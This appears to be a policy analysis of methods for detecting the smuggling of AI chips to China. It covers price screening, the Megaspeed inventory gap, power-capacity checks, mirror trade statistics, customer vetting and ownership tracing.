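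Researchers can also test a filter on artificial data in which they know which sales are fraudulent. *Tempered positive Linnik processes and their representations* (2021) argues that developers of anti-fraud methods need many such data sets, with statistical properties that match real trade. For AI chips, the results of a simulation would depend heavily on the share of diverted sales that have abnormal prices, which is unknown. If 200 of 10,000 simulated sales involved diversion and a fifth of those had abnormal prices, even a perfect price test would find only 40 of the 200.

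There appears to be no public test of price screening on AI chip sales, using either regression or the interquartile method. BIS could run a small test with records it can already obtain, by checking whether prices distinguish invoices in proven diversion cases from invoices for servers that inspectors have found where they were supposed to be. The proven cases would not be typical, since most came to light through tips or other investigations. But if even their prices looked normal, there would be little reason to build a larger system.

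### Innocent reasons for an unusual price

Most large price differences between AI servers probably have nothing to do with diversion. For each common cause, an additional record can usually show whether the explanation is true:

| Cause | Effect on the price | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Volume discount | Lower per server on large orders | The seller's price list or framework contract, with total purchases for the year |
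| Bundled networking | Higher per server | An itemised invoice and the network supplier's own invoice |
| Shortage | Higher, especially for quick delivery | Order and delivery dates, and quotes to other customers that week |
| Memory costs | Higher when memory is expensive or the server holds more of it | The parts list and the seller's memory purchases at the time |
| Older stock | Often lower, sometimes based on an old price list | Serial numbers and the date the seller acquired the servers |
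| Transfer within a company group | Higher or lower than the market price | Ownership records and the group's internal pricing documents |

A volume discount may be based on a year's purchases instead of a single order. A customer that buys four servers a month may pay the per-server price for an order of 48, which would look suspiciously low to an analyst with only one invoice. The price also depends on the seller's place in the supply chain. CNAS expects that large Chinese buyers get lower prices by negotiating with suppliers further up the chain, and lawful buyers presumably do too. A regulator should therefore compare resellers' prices with those of other resellers, not with those of Super Micro or Dell.

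Bundling chips with other goods can hide their price as well as raise it. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS found in Chinese universities' purchases were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, but they were part of multimillion-dollar contracts. If a $5 million contract covers servers, software, installation and laboratory equipment, the seller can assign almost any price to the chips without changing the total. An itemised invoice helps only if the prices of the other items are also plausible.

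Shortages and memory costs affect many buyers at once, so the month term in the regression should account for much of their effect, but it will not account for all of it. Two customers may take delivery in the same month even though one ordered in January and the other placed a rush order the week before delivery. Memory costs also vary by machine, because two servers with identical Nvidia chips can have very different amounts of ordinary memory. The analyst therefore needs the full configuration and the date the parties agreed the price, neither of which is in a customs total.

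A low price can be innocent if the stock is old. A reseller might sell a server in May that it bought in November, before prices rose, and the serial number would lead to the November purchase. But the same record could show that another customer had owned the server in between, which would be a good reason to ask how the reseller got it back.

Prices within a company group may reflect tax planning instead of the market. If a Singaporean company sells servers to its Malaysian subsidiary at 20% above the usual price, it may be moving profit to Singapore. UNCTAD also mentions sales through intermediaries in tax havens, where the company on the invoice may never handle the goods. A regulator can use ownership records to explain the price, but still has to establish who uses the servers.

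American tariffs are now another lawful reason for prices to differ. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff, announced in January 2026, on certain advanced chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere. The tariff on $400,000 worth of covered chips is $100,000. A customer whose chips travel directly from Taiwan to Malaysia would not pay it. The American import declaration and duty receipt would show whether the tariff explains a high price.

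These records often come from the company under suspicion, which may have invented them. In the Taiwanese case, SETN reports separate allegations that people involved issued false invoices to embezzle company assets. The alleged motive was different, but a seller's accounts can be wrong even when they look complete. An invoice is more convincing if the buyer's bank payment, the network supplier's accounts and the delivery record all match it.

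### Proposals to make sellers report prices

Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for regular price reporting on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald examine ten checks that BIS could introduce within about a year, and none is a price test. One involves collecting invoices and purchase orders to compare the parties, quantities and destinations with the licence. They rate its effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could avoid some licensing if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation.

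The draft regulation that CNAS attached to its notification proposal comes closest to price reporting. The previous owner would have to send BIS a spreadsheet of serial numbers and ownership details, along with "a purchase order if one exists". The spreadsheet has no column for price, but a purchase order normally states the price, so BIS could still receive many prices.

BIS would not receive all of them, because the draft covers only transfers of more than 100 controlled items in any three months. If BIS counted a server as one item, the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would fall below that threshold. A purchase order also doesn't prove what the buyer paid. The order for 232 servers was priced at $61.8 million, but the manufacturer never completed the sale. An invoice and a payment record would be better evidence, though they come later.

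Price reporting would mainly fill the gap in BIS's records of resales between foreign companies. With enough reports, BIS could calculate ordinary prices for each chip model and see which resellers regularly charge more. Reading the documents need not take many staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the comparison of export documents, and the models could extract prices at the same time.

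Sellers would worry that their prices, as well as their customer lists, could leak. A reseller's prices reveal its margins and the discounts it has negotiated. A competitor that obtained them could undercut the reseller, and a large customer could demand the same terms as other buyers. Even if the law protected the figures, a foreign company might doubt that an American agency would keep them from American competitors.

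False declarations are a more serious problem for detection. A reseller and a front company can agree to report a price of $550,000 per server and settle another $150,000 through a separate consulting contract. A false report would expose the reseller to penalties, and bank records might later prove the fraud, but investigators would need a reason other than the reported price to examine those records. Diverters would also learn from compulsory reporting that BIS was watching prices, which would encourage them to choose ordinary ones.

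BIS could estimate normal prices for the most common servers from a sample of sales, without building a permanent database of everybody's commercial terms. Each year it could request invoices and proof of payment for a few hundred randomly chosen sales, using its powers over American companies and making compliance a licence condition for foreign ones. It could then compare the invoice from any suspicious sale with the sample.

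## Comparing chips sold with chips installed

A front company can pay an ordinary price for its servers, but it cannot show them to an inspector once it has sent them to China. Investigators can therefore add up the chips a company has received and check how many it still has. Accountants call this a reconciliation. For AI chips, the two sides should match:

chips received − chips resold − chips returned − chips scrapped = chips installed + chips in storage

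Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has received 10,000 chips. It can document that it sold 1,000, returned 200 to the manufacturer and scrapped 100, so it should still have 8,700. If inspectors find 7,900 in data centres and 500 in a warehouse, 300 are missing.

This comparison is easy to get wrong. If the delivery records run to 30 November but the inspection took place on 1 October, all the chips delivered in between will seem to be missing. Manufacturers also replace faulty chips, and an analyst who counts the replacement but overlooks the return will expect one chip too many. Even if the totals match, chips may have been diverted, because a company could borrow another company's servers for the inspection. Inspectors could detect this by checking serial numbers, provided they have a list of the chips the company bought.

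### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

The biggest public attempt at such a count concerns Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that accounts for much of the capacity on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. According to Thairath Online, Bloomberg used customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia to calculate that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half were Blackwells. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and, according to Grunewald, found about 86,000 chips.

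The remaining 50,000 are 37% of the total. Epoch AI values them at about $1.7 billion and treats 80% of them as B200s. The 50,000 figure is imports minus chips found, with no adjustment for resales, returns or scrapped chips.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. Nvidia did not say how many chips it found. Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia "counted every one".

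Lawful companies do keep chips in storage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. But if each of the 50,000 chips could have earned $2 an hour, less than half of what a B300 rented for at the time, leaving them in a warehouse cost Megaspeed $2.4 million a day. A delay of a few months is believable, but a year would need a good explanation.

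Some of the gap may come from mismatched dates. Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. If the 136,000 figure includes these chips and Nvidia finished counting before they arrived, they explain 35% of the gap. Faulty chips would explain less, because even if 5% of everything Megaspeed imported had failed, that would be only 6,800 chips.

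The customs data may also count some chips twice. Megaspeed uses data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, so a server it imported into one country and later moved to the other could appear in both countries' records. Bloomberg may have removed such duplicates.

Bloomberg found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners by 50,000 in figures it gave US officials. Yet in mid-November 2025, Nvidia had told Bloomberg that its inventory checks found everything where it should be. Nvidia may have compared the 86,000 chips it had found with a sales total that was missing 50,000, in which case the two would have matched, but it has not confirmed this. The undercount shows why inspectors need a delivery figure that doesn't come only from the seller.

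Even the 86,000 is uncertain. Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Those two operators might have known the servers under another company's name, or Nvidia's list might have been wrong. Nvidia declined to comment.

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. On 12 November 2026 it announced that a US law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (The New Indian Express, 2026). A census that Megaspeed pays for will be more convincing if BIS receives the serial numbers and can choose which servers to inspect.

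### What investigators had established by December 2026

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, and House Democrats have since asked whether officials impeded the earlier inquiry.

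The statement does not give the result of the inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) places the inspection in Singapore, but the customs data put the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, so the inspection is unlikely to have established where they all were. The "no sell" list did not stop deliveries either, since the 17,544 GB300s arrived five months later. Nvidia says its ban has been in place since June 2025. The chips could have come from another company's stock, or through a buyer that Nvidia did not know was connected to Megaspeed.

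On 23 November 2026, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes. Singapore is still investigating the company. According to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had questioned former Megaspeed chief executive Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution.

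A few days later, Bloomberg reported on a site linked to Alice Huang and traced one GB300 rack there to the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample (Voltgrid News, *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample*, 2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got from there to Shanghai. The rack is strong physical evidence that restricted chips reached the site, but it holds only 72 of them.

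The most serious allegations came on 8 December, when the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment in the Super Micro case. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, reports that prosecutors accuse a Super Micro co-founder of telling a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors also allege that a Chinese electronics executive, acting for Megaspeed, financed server purchases and helped coordinate shipments to China.

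If those servers held eight chips each, more than 8,000 chips went to Megaspeed on invoices that named a Japanese customer. A search of sales records for Megaspeed's name would miss all of them. Neither the indictment nor Nvidia's public statements list where the 50,000 chips are.

A small random inspection could settle much of this dispute. If 37% of the chips were missing and inspectors asked to see ten chips chosen at random from the serial numbers sold to Megaspeed, the chance of finding all ten would be about 1%. If only 5% were missing, inspectors would need to ask for 59 chips to have a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing.

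Nvidia also plans to require location checks on chips at cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

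### Power, buildings and money

Investigators can check, without visiting every site, whether a buyer has the data-centre capacity to run its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg also found gaps between Megaspeed's declared data-centre capacity and its imports.

The missing chips can be converted into electricity. Nvidia's specifications for its DGX B200 server, which holds eight chips, give a maximum power of about 14.3 kilowatts. If all 50,000 chips were B200s, they would fill 6,250 servers:

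6,250 × 14.3 kilowatts = 89,375 kilowatts, or about 89 megawatts

Cooling and electrical losses might add 30%, for a total of 116 megawatts. If only 80% of the chips were B200s and the rest were H100s, in servers that draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, the figure before cooling would be 84 megawatts. Either way, Megaspeed would have needed the equivalent of a large data centre just for the chips Nvidia could not initially find.

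A lease usually states how much power a tenant may use, and an electricity bill shows how much electricity the tenant used. Running 50,000 chips at a total of 89 megawatts for 30 days takes about 64,000 megawatt-hours. If a company claims to be running that many chips in a building that used a tenth of that electricity, most of the chips are switched off or somewhere else. The comparison is harder in a shared building, where the landlord may have one meter for several tenants.

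The capacity test is most useful against a buyer that has no building and no contract for one. It is less reliable for other buyers, because a diverter can lease a suitable building and leave it half empty, and an honest company's new building may be late.

A buyer's finances are harder to judge. Megaspeed's imports cost about $33,800 per chip. To recover that over three years, it would have to rent out each chip around the clock for $1.29 an hour, before paying for electricity, buildings and interest. Rents were well above that, so a genuine cloud company could have justified the purchases.

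Grunewald cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese technology company Alibaba lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Alibaba also rented chips from Megaspeed, so it may have made the loan to secure capacity, as a large customer might. The loan would also make sense if Alibaba were in effect buying the chips for itself through a foreign company. Investigators would need the loan agreement to see who controlled the chips and who would get them if Megaspeed stopped paying.

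Staff numbers are weaker evidence. New York Times reporters found two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025. That is very few for a company with billions of dollars' worth of servers, but data-centre landlords can do much of the physical work.

### Order patterns worth testing

Some orders look odd before any chips go missing. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and set up a Malaysian subsidiary, which quickly bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military. BIS could search for similar cases by comparing each buyer's orders with the company's age and earlier purchases.

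That search would also turn up many honest AI companies. Several American cloud companies grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars in revenue within a few years. It would be better to compare a buyer with other new cloud companies with data centres that inspectors have seen. If those companies typically lease a building before they order servers, a buyer that orders servers first is worth contacting.

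Purchases may also jump after a rule change. Suppose shipments to one country rise from 1,000 to 4,000 chips a month after Washington tightens its controls on China, while shipments to similar countries double. Doubling would have brought this country to 2,000, which leaves another 2,000 chips a month unexplained. Diversion could account for them, but so could demand for rented chips. Chinese companies that could no longer buy chips at home rented more of them abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026, and the cloud providers they rented from needed more servers.

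A third pattern is a cluster of orders just below a limit. Banks look for customers who repeatedly deposit slightly less than $10,000 in cash, the amount at which American banks must file a report. BIS could look for orders just below the November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A data centre using H200s in eight-chip servers could have at most 94 servers under that limit. If 40 such data centres had between 85 and 94 servers and only six had between 95 and 104, operators would clearly be paying attention to the limit.

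Staying below it is legal, however, and an operator may just want to avoid the paperwork. The next step would be to check whether several of the 40 sites share an owner or a network connection, because the rule requires operators to count linked sites together.

Regulators can also compare the power needed by all the chips sold to a country with the capacity of its data centres. The unnamed customer in the Super Micro case, which allegedly lacked room for its servers, was reportedly a Bangkok company whose purchases needed over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres had a capacity of a few hundred megawatts. This comparison is crude because new data centres open all the time and published figures lag behind, but a single little-known buyer should not need a large fraction of a country's capacity.

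### How C4ADS combined its records

In its September 2026 study, C4ADS used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records, each of which covers a different part of the chips' route.

The Chinese records show that universities and research institutions bought the 56 restricted chips through what C4ADS calls "uncredentialed companies", and most of them had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. These records are good evidence that the chips were for sale in China, but they don't identify the exporter.

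The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced through trade data give investigators companies and dates to follow up, but the method mostly finds shippers who described their goods honestly. The search of Chinese purchases has a similar weakness, because public institutions publish many of their contracts and private AI companies generally don't.

C4ADS used ownership records to examine Megaspeed and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners that "may have ties" to China. MEXC reported that Nvidia had earlier maintained that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Both statements could be true if the registered shareholders are not Chinese but hold their shares for someone who is. The C4ADS finding is also tentative, which makes it a weak basis for a licensing decision.

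These sources are more useful together than separately. If a Vietnamese exporter appears in the trade data, an investigator can look up its directors and check whether they also run a company that sells to Chinese universities. The study is mainly useful for identifying companies to investigate.

### Mirror statistics

Two governments normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. Comparing the two totals is called mirror statistics. Juniewicz used this method to find the $3.2 billion gap between Malaysian and Chinese server records.

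Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used this comparison to study tax evasion, in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). For each of many products, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. Importers who want to pay less tax have a reason to deceive Chinese customs, but the exporters have much less reason to deceive customs in Hong Kong. Evasion should therefore make the import figure too small, especially for highly taxed products. In simplified form, they estimated:

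log(Hong Kong's exports ÷ China's imports) = a + b × tax rate + e

The constant a captures errors that affect every product, and e captures errors particular to one product. The estimate of b was about 3, so each extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% larger. The ratio of exports to imports would be about 35% higher for a product taxed at 30% than for one taxed at 20%.

They also found the gap was smaller when similar products had high taxes too. This suggests some importers were declaring their goods as a similar product with a lower tax, which saves them money only if such a product exists.

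The design is strong because it does not treat every gap as evasion. Customs officers make mistakes and freight costs raise import values, but there is little reason for either effect to grow with the tax rate. Fisman and Wei could therefore learn about evasion from figures that were individually unreliable.

Chip smugglers usually have the opposite incentive. They need to deceive the exporting country or the United States, while China generally allows the goods in. Fisman and Wei's *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009) studies a trade more like this. Many countries restrict exports of antiques that can legally enter the United States, and the paper compares American import records with the exporting countries' records. American import figures exceeded the exporters' by more when the exporting country was more corrupt, and the pattern did not appear for toys.

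Juniewicz's gap is in the same direction. A stronger test would compare it with the gap for goods that nobody needs to smuggle. Suppose the ratio of Chinese-recorded imports to Malaysian-recorded exports rose from 1.5 to 6 for servers after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, but stayed at 1.5 for washing machines. General flaws in the two countries' statistics would not explain that difference, though a boom in Malaysian-made servers sold lawfully through Hong Kong might.

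### False gaps in trade and billing figures

Re-exports cause much of the trouble. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. Here is what customs services would typically record for a server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Singapore and Malaysia:

| Journey | Exporting side | Importing side |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Singapore | Export to Singapore | Import from Taiwan |
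| Singapore to Malaysia | Re-export to Malaysia | Import from Taiwan |
| Malaysia to China | Re-export to China, if the smuggler declares it | Import from Taiwan |

Malaysia's figures may include this server as a re-export to China, but China's figures for imports from Malaysia do not. If the smuggler hides it from Malaysian customs, neither set of figures includes it, so comparing them shows no gap. The discrepancy appears instead between Taiwan's and China's figures, where it is hard to distinguish from the discrepancy created by the many Taiwanese goods that lawfully reach China through Hong Kong.

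Product codes create other false gaps. Countries use the same first six digits, but exporters and importers can classify the same machine differently. If the exporter calls it a computer and the importer calls it a computer part, the computer code will show too few imports and the parts code too many. Adding the two codes together removes the false gap, but it also mixes AI servers with a large trade in ordinary equipment, which makes a real gap of a few hundred million dollars hard to see.

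Billing addresses can produce the largest errors. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or $23.7 billion, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of total revenue, or under $2.6 billion. An analyst who compared the two figures would count more than $21 billion of products as missing, even if all of them had gone to lawful customers elsewhere.

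Delivery addresses are a better starting point, but investigators still have to follow each later shipment. In Singapore's prosecution involving servers worth $390 million, the authorities knew that the machines had gone on to Malaysia. But the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that they did not know for certain whether Malaysia "was a final destination" (Fortune, 2025). Singapore had to ask the Malaysian and American governments for help.

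## Checking the customer named in a licence application

Singapore could not determine where the servers had gone, partly because it began looking after they had left. Before anything ships, a seller or BIS can check whether the buyer exists at its address, who owns it, whether its business needs the chips, and whether its details match those of other applicants. Once the goods are moving, BIS can also compare the shipments with the licence.

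### What BIS expects sellers to ask

BIS sets out its expectations in "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags, a supplement to its regulations. A seller may rely on what the customer says if the sale raises no red flags and no specific rule requires more. If there is a red flag, the seller can't rely on the customer's statements until it has an explanation. If it can't get one, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait for a response.

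Avellar and Grunewald pick out two red flags from the guidance: an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, and a configuration unsuitable for the declared location. An order for liquid-cooled servers for a building with only air cooling would be an example of the second. The guidance also covers buyers who have little business background, know little about the product but want it anyway, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. Another red flag is a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance. This is especially relevant to AI servers, because a buyer who plans to send them to China has little use for a support contract that Nvidia won't honour there.

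Another red flag in the guidance is a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item that would normally be financed. Buyers don't pay for $5 million server orders in banknotes, so for AI servers a payment from an unrelated company is a more useful warning. The seller can see the payer's name on its own bank statement, without help from a foreign government. But a careful front company will pass the money through its own account first, so the payer's name will match the customer's.

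The ban on self-blinding means that sellers may not avoid learning such facts. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. Keeping the compliance department uninformed does not protect a company either, because BIS can treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge. The manufacturer that put the 232-server Thai order on hold acted in line with the guidance.

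These rules work best when the seller wants to comply and the buyer is careless. A front company that has a plausible website, orders a sensible number of servers and pays from its own account may raise no red flags. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by requiring ownership checks for the sales it covers, even when nothing looks wrong.

### An empty office in Beijing

BIS approved a Chinese company called New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. When New York Times reporters went to its registered address, in an industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, they found a hollow building with wires hanging in place of lights. The building's directory did not list the company. New Matrix had passed the Commerce Department's review for national security risks, but the reporters found very little evidence that it existed (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri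 için onay verdi, Trump yönetiminden vizeyi alan Çinli şirketlerin*, a Turkish edition of their report).

The reporters also found an empty office when they visited the address of a second approved company, Maginfra, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). Neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

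An empty office is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that a company is fake. Companies often register at one address and work at another, and New Matrix was only about 17 months old. It might also have planned to hire a factory to build the servers. The site where the servers would be assembled and the chips stored matters more. An H200 application has to describe the security of the recipient's site, so BIS should have had a location to check. If that site was empty too, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

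A regulator can easily check an address by looking at recent street photographs, phoning the building's management, asking for a lease or having an official from a nearby consulate visit. But a shell company can pass these checks easily too, because anyone can rent a furnished office and hire a receptionist. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* cites former US officials as saying that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set up a shell company in days. Uncovering what the company does may take years, or may never happen.

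### Tracing the owner

The purpose of an ownership check depends on where the buyer is. If the buyer is in Malaysia, the seller mainly needs to know whether the buyer has a Chinese parent company. New Matrix is openly Chinese, so the important question was whether it had ties to the Chinese military or to companies that the United States had blacklisted.

Chinese company records link New Matrix's owner to Wise Road, a private equity fund that Washington put on a trade blacklist in 2024 (彭, 2026, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*). Two analysts suspect that companies connected to Wise Road set up New Matrix as a cover, but the US government has not confirmed this. HardverFokusz.hu names the founder as Li Bin and also links him to Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company with Chinese state backing. Li Bin is a common name, so a match on the name alone would be very weak evidence. An investigator would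 need an identity number, a shared address or a document showing that the same man worked at both companies.

A screening program can miss the company that controls a customer if it multiplies ownership stakes along a chain of companies and flags only results above 50%. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60% of a cloud company in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company only 36% of the cloud company's profits, so the program would not flag it. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the cloud company, so it can still decide who uses the chips. The program could also miss three funds that have the same manager, own 17% each and together hold a majority.

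CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (4 December 2026) reported that the Chinese government partly owns a company that Nvidia calls a core strategic partner in Southeast Asia, and that the company works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. A minority stake does not by itself give a company a Chinese headquarters or parent, so this partner may fall outside the headquarters requirement. A seller would still want to know whether the government can appoint directors or has priority access to the computers.

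Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for sales that BIS defines as high-risk. Exporters' current checks mostly consist of collecting a company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts. Under the proposal, the exporter would also collect:

- the whole ownership structure, with shareholding percentages
- the names of directors, senior executives and significant shareholders
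- the address of every site where the chips would run

It would compare the names with five US government lists of restricted companies and people, probably using commercial software that searches company records. It would then certify to BIS that it had resolved any red flags.

They rate these enhanced checks as medium in effectiveness, which on their scale means that a check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can get round it. The main weakness is that the software may miss an owner hidden behind several companies if its records are old or incomplete. The check also covers the customer only as it is on the day of the sale, and a Chinese company could buy the customer a month later.

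The two researchers also give a medium rating to their plan for independent auditors to confirm that exporters have done these checks. Exporters would report which customers had bought enough chips to need an audit, so a dishonest exporter could leave some out. BIS could catch some omissions by comparing the audit reports with licences and export filings. All the ratings are the researchers' judgement, since nobody has tested these methods on known front companies.

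### Does the buyer need these chips?

A company's accounts, annual reports and website usually show roughly what it does. If a biology laboratory with 40 staff wants 2,000 H200s, the seller can ask what it will run on them, who will operate them and where the money will come from. The laboratory may have a good answer, such as a new grant and a contract with a data centre.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low, which on their scale means a buyer with moderate resources could defeat it alone. A smuggler can register a company that claims to offer cloud computing, or buy an existing one, and a cloud company can justify almost any number of chips. They think the check works best for customers in places with a low risk of diversion, or as one of several checks.

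*Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China* quotes the Justice Department as saying that Janford Realtor, the Florida company in the case of the 400 A100s smuggled to China, did no property business despite its name. Two of the defendants allegedly owned and controlled the company and used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them illegally. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that four people were under arrest by November 2025.

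Any seller who compared Janford's name with its order should have doubted that a property company needed the chips. But prosecutors say the chips came through an electronics company in Alabama whose operator was also part of the scheme. Whoever sold to the Alabama company presumably saw nothing unusual in an electronics business buying electronics. The Alabama operator, the only seller who dealt with Janford, allegedly already knew where the chips were going. Checking a customer's business doesn't help when the person responsible for the check is part of the scheme.

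The payments were also odd. The indictment lists nine wire transfers and describes money going from two Chinese companies to Janford and the Alabama business. The payers' names would have been a red flag for an honest seller, and they gave investigators a connection to China that did not depend on the shipping papers, which prosecutors describe as unreliable. A senior Justice Department official accused the group of "falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts, and misleading U.S. authorities" in a statement quoted by SFist (2025).

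These details come from an indictment, which requires only that a grand jury find probable cause. A guilty plea is stronger evidence because the defendant admits the offence, usually with a written account of what happened. A conviction at trial means a jury found the charges proved beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator using such cases to learn what front companies look like should treat the three kinds separately, or it may design its checks around features of companies that turn out to be innocent.

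### Linking applicants to one another

A front company may look suspicious only when its file is compared with another company's. CSIS gives the hypothetical example of an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" that has the same telephone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. An official reading only the tractor company's application would see nothing unusual about the number, so there is reason to store the records together.

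The links can run through several companies. In this invented example, the first three companies have never traded with one another:

| Company | Director | Telephone | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant in Malaysia, 2024 | Director 1 | Number A | Office tower with 900 registered companies |
| Applicant in Singapore, 2025 | Director 2 | Number A | Small office |
| Applicant in Thailand, 2026 | Director 2 | Number B | Same office tower as the Malaysian applicant |
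| Company on the Entity List | Director 3 | Number B | Shenzhen |

The Malaysian and Singaporean applicants share a telephone number, the Singaporean and Thai applicants share a director, and the Thai applicant shares another telephone number with the blacklisted company. A knowledge graph, which is a database that stores companies, people, telephone numbers and addresses as connected points, can find this chain of links in seconds.

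The shared office tower is almost no evidence of a connection, because 900 companies use it. Company-formation agents let thousands of clients register at one address, and many of them are honest. A private telephone number that appears in only two files is much better evidence. Even so, the path becomes less certain with each link. If each of the three links has an 80% chance of being real rather than a coincidence or a typing error, the chance that all three are real is about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

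Accidental matches also become more common as the database grows. Among 2,000 applicants there are 1,999,000 possible pairs. If only one unrelated pair in 100,000 shares a detail by accident, BIS would still find about 20 false matches. It would also miss real matches when the same telephone number appears in different formats, or the same Chinese surname is spelled Li on one form and Lee on another. Somebody has to standardise the records before comparing them, and read the original documents before acting on a match.

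Patents and staff records can reveal links that an application form does not ask about. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Maginfra shares patents and personnel with Inspur, a Chinese server company that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military. Patent databases permanently name the inventors and the original owner, so a patent link is harder to erase than a shared telephone number. These overlaps justify asking Maginfra who controls it, but they do not prove that Inspur does, because engineers change jobs and companies sometimes hold patents jointly.

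In a CSIS study written soon after the October 2022 controls, current and former BIS staff said that the agency's main databases crashed routinely and that analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Excel. CSIS recommended spending about $25 million a year for five years on better technology, and estimated that this could make analysts five to ten times as productive. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in 2026 that BIS still had outdated technology and a relatively small budget. With better software, analysts would also find more companies that somebody has to visit, but CSIS reported that they were already finding enough to occupy all the enforcement staff.

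### Comparing shipments with the licence

After BIS grants a licence, it can add up the export filings under that licence number and check whether the recipients and quantities match what it approved. This should work unusually well for H200s. Every lawful shipment to China has to pass through an American laboratory and then leave the United States, so each one should produce a filing.

Licensing data are rarely public. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published on 19 November, reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, or 26%. The approved total covers all the Chinese buyers, not only those with alleged military ties.

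EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for seven buyers, which cover 572,000 of these chips:

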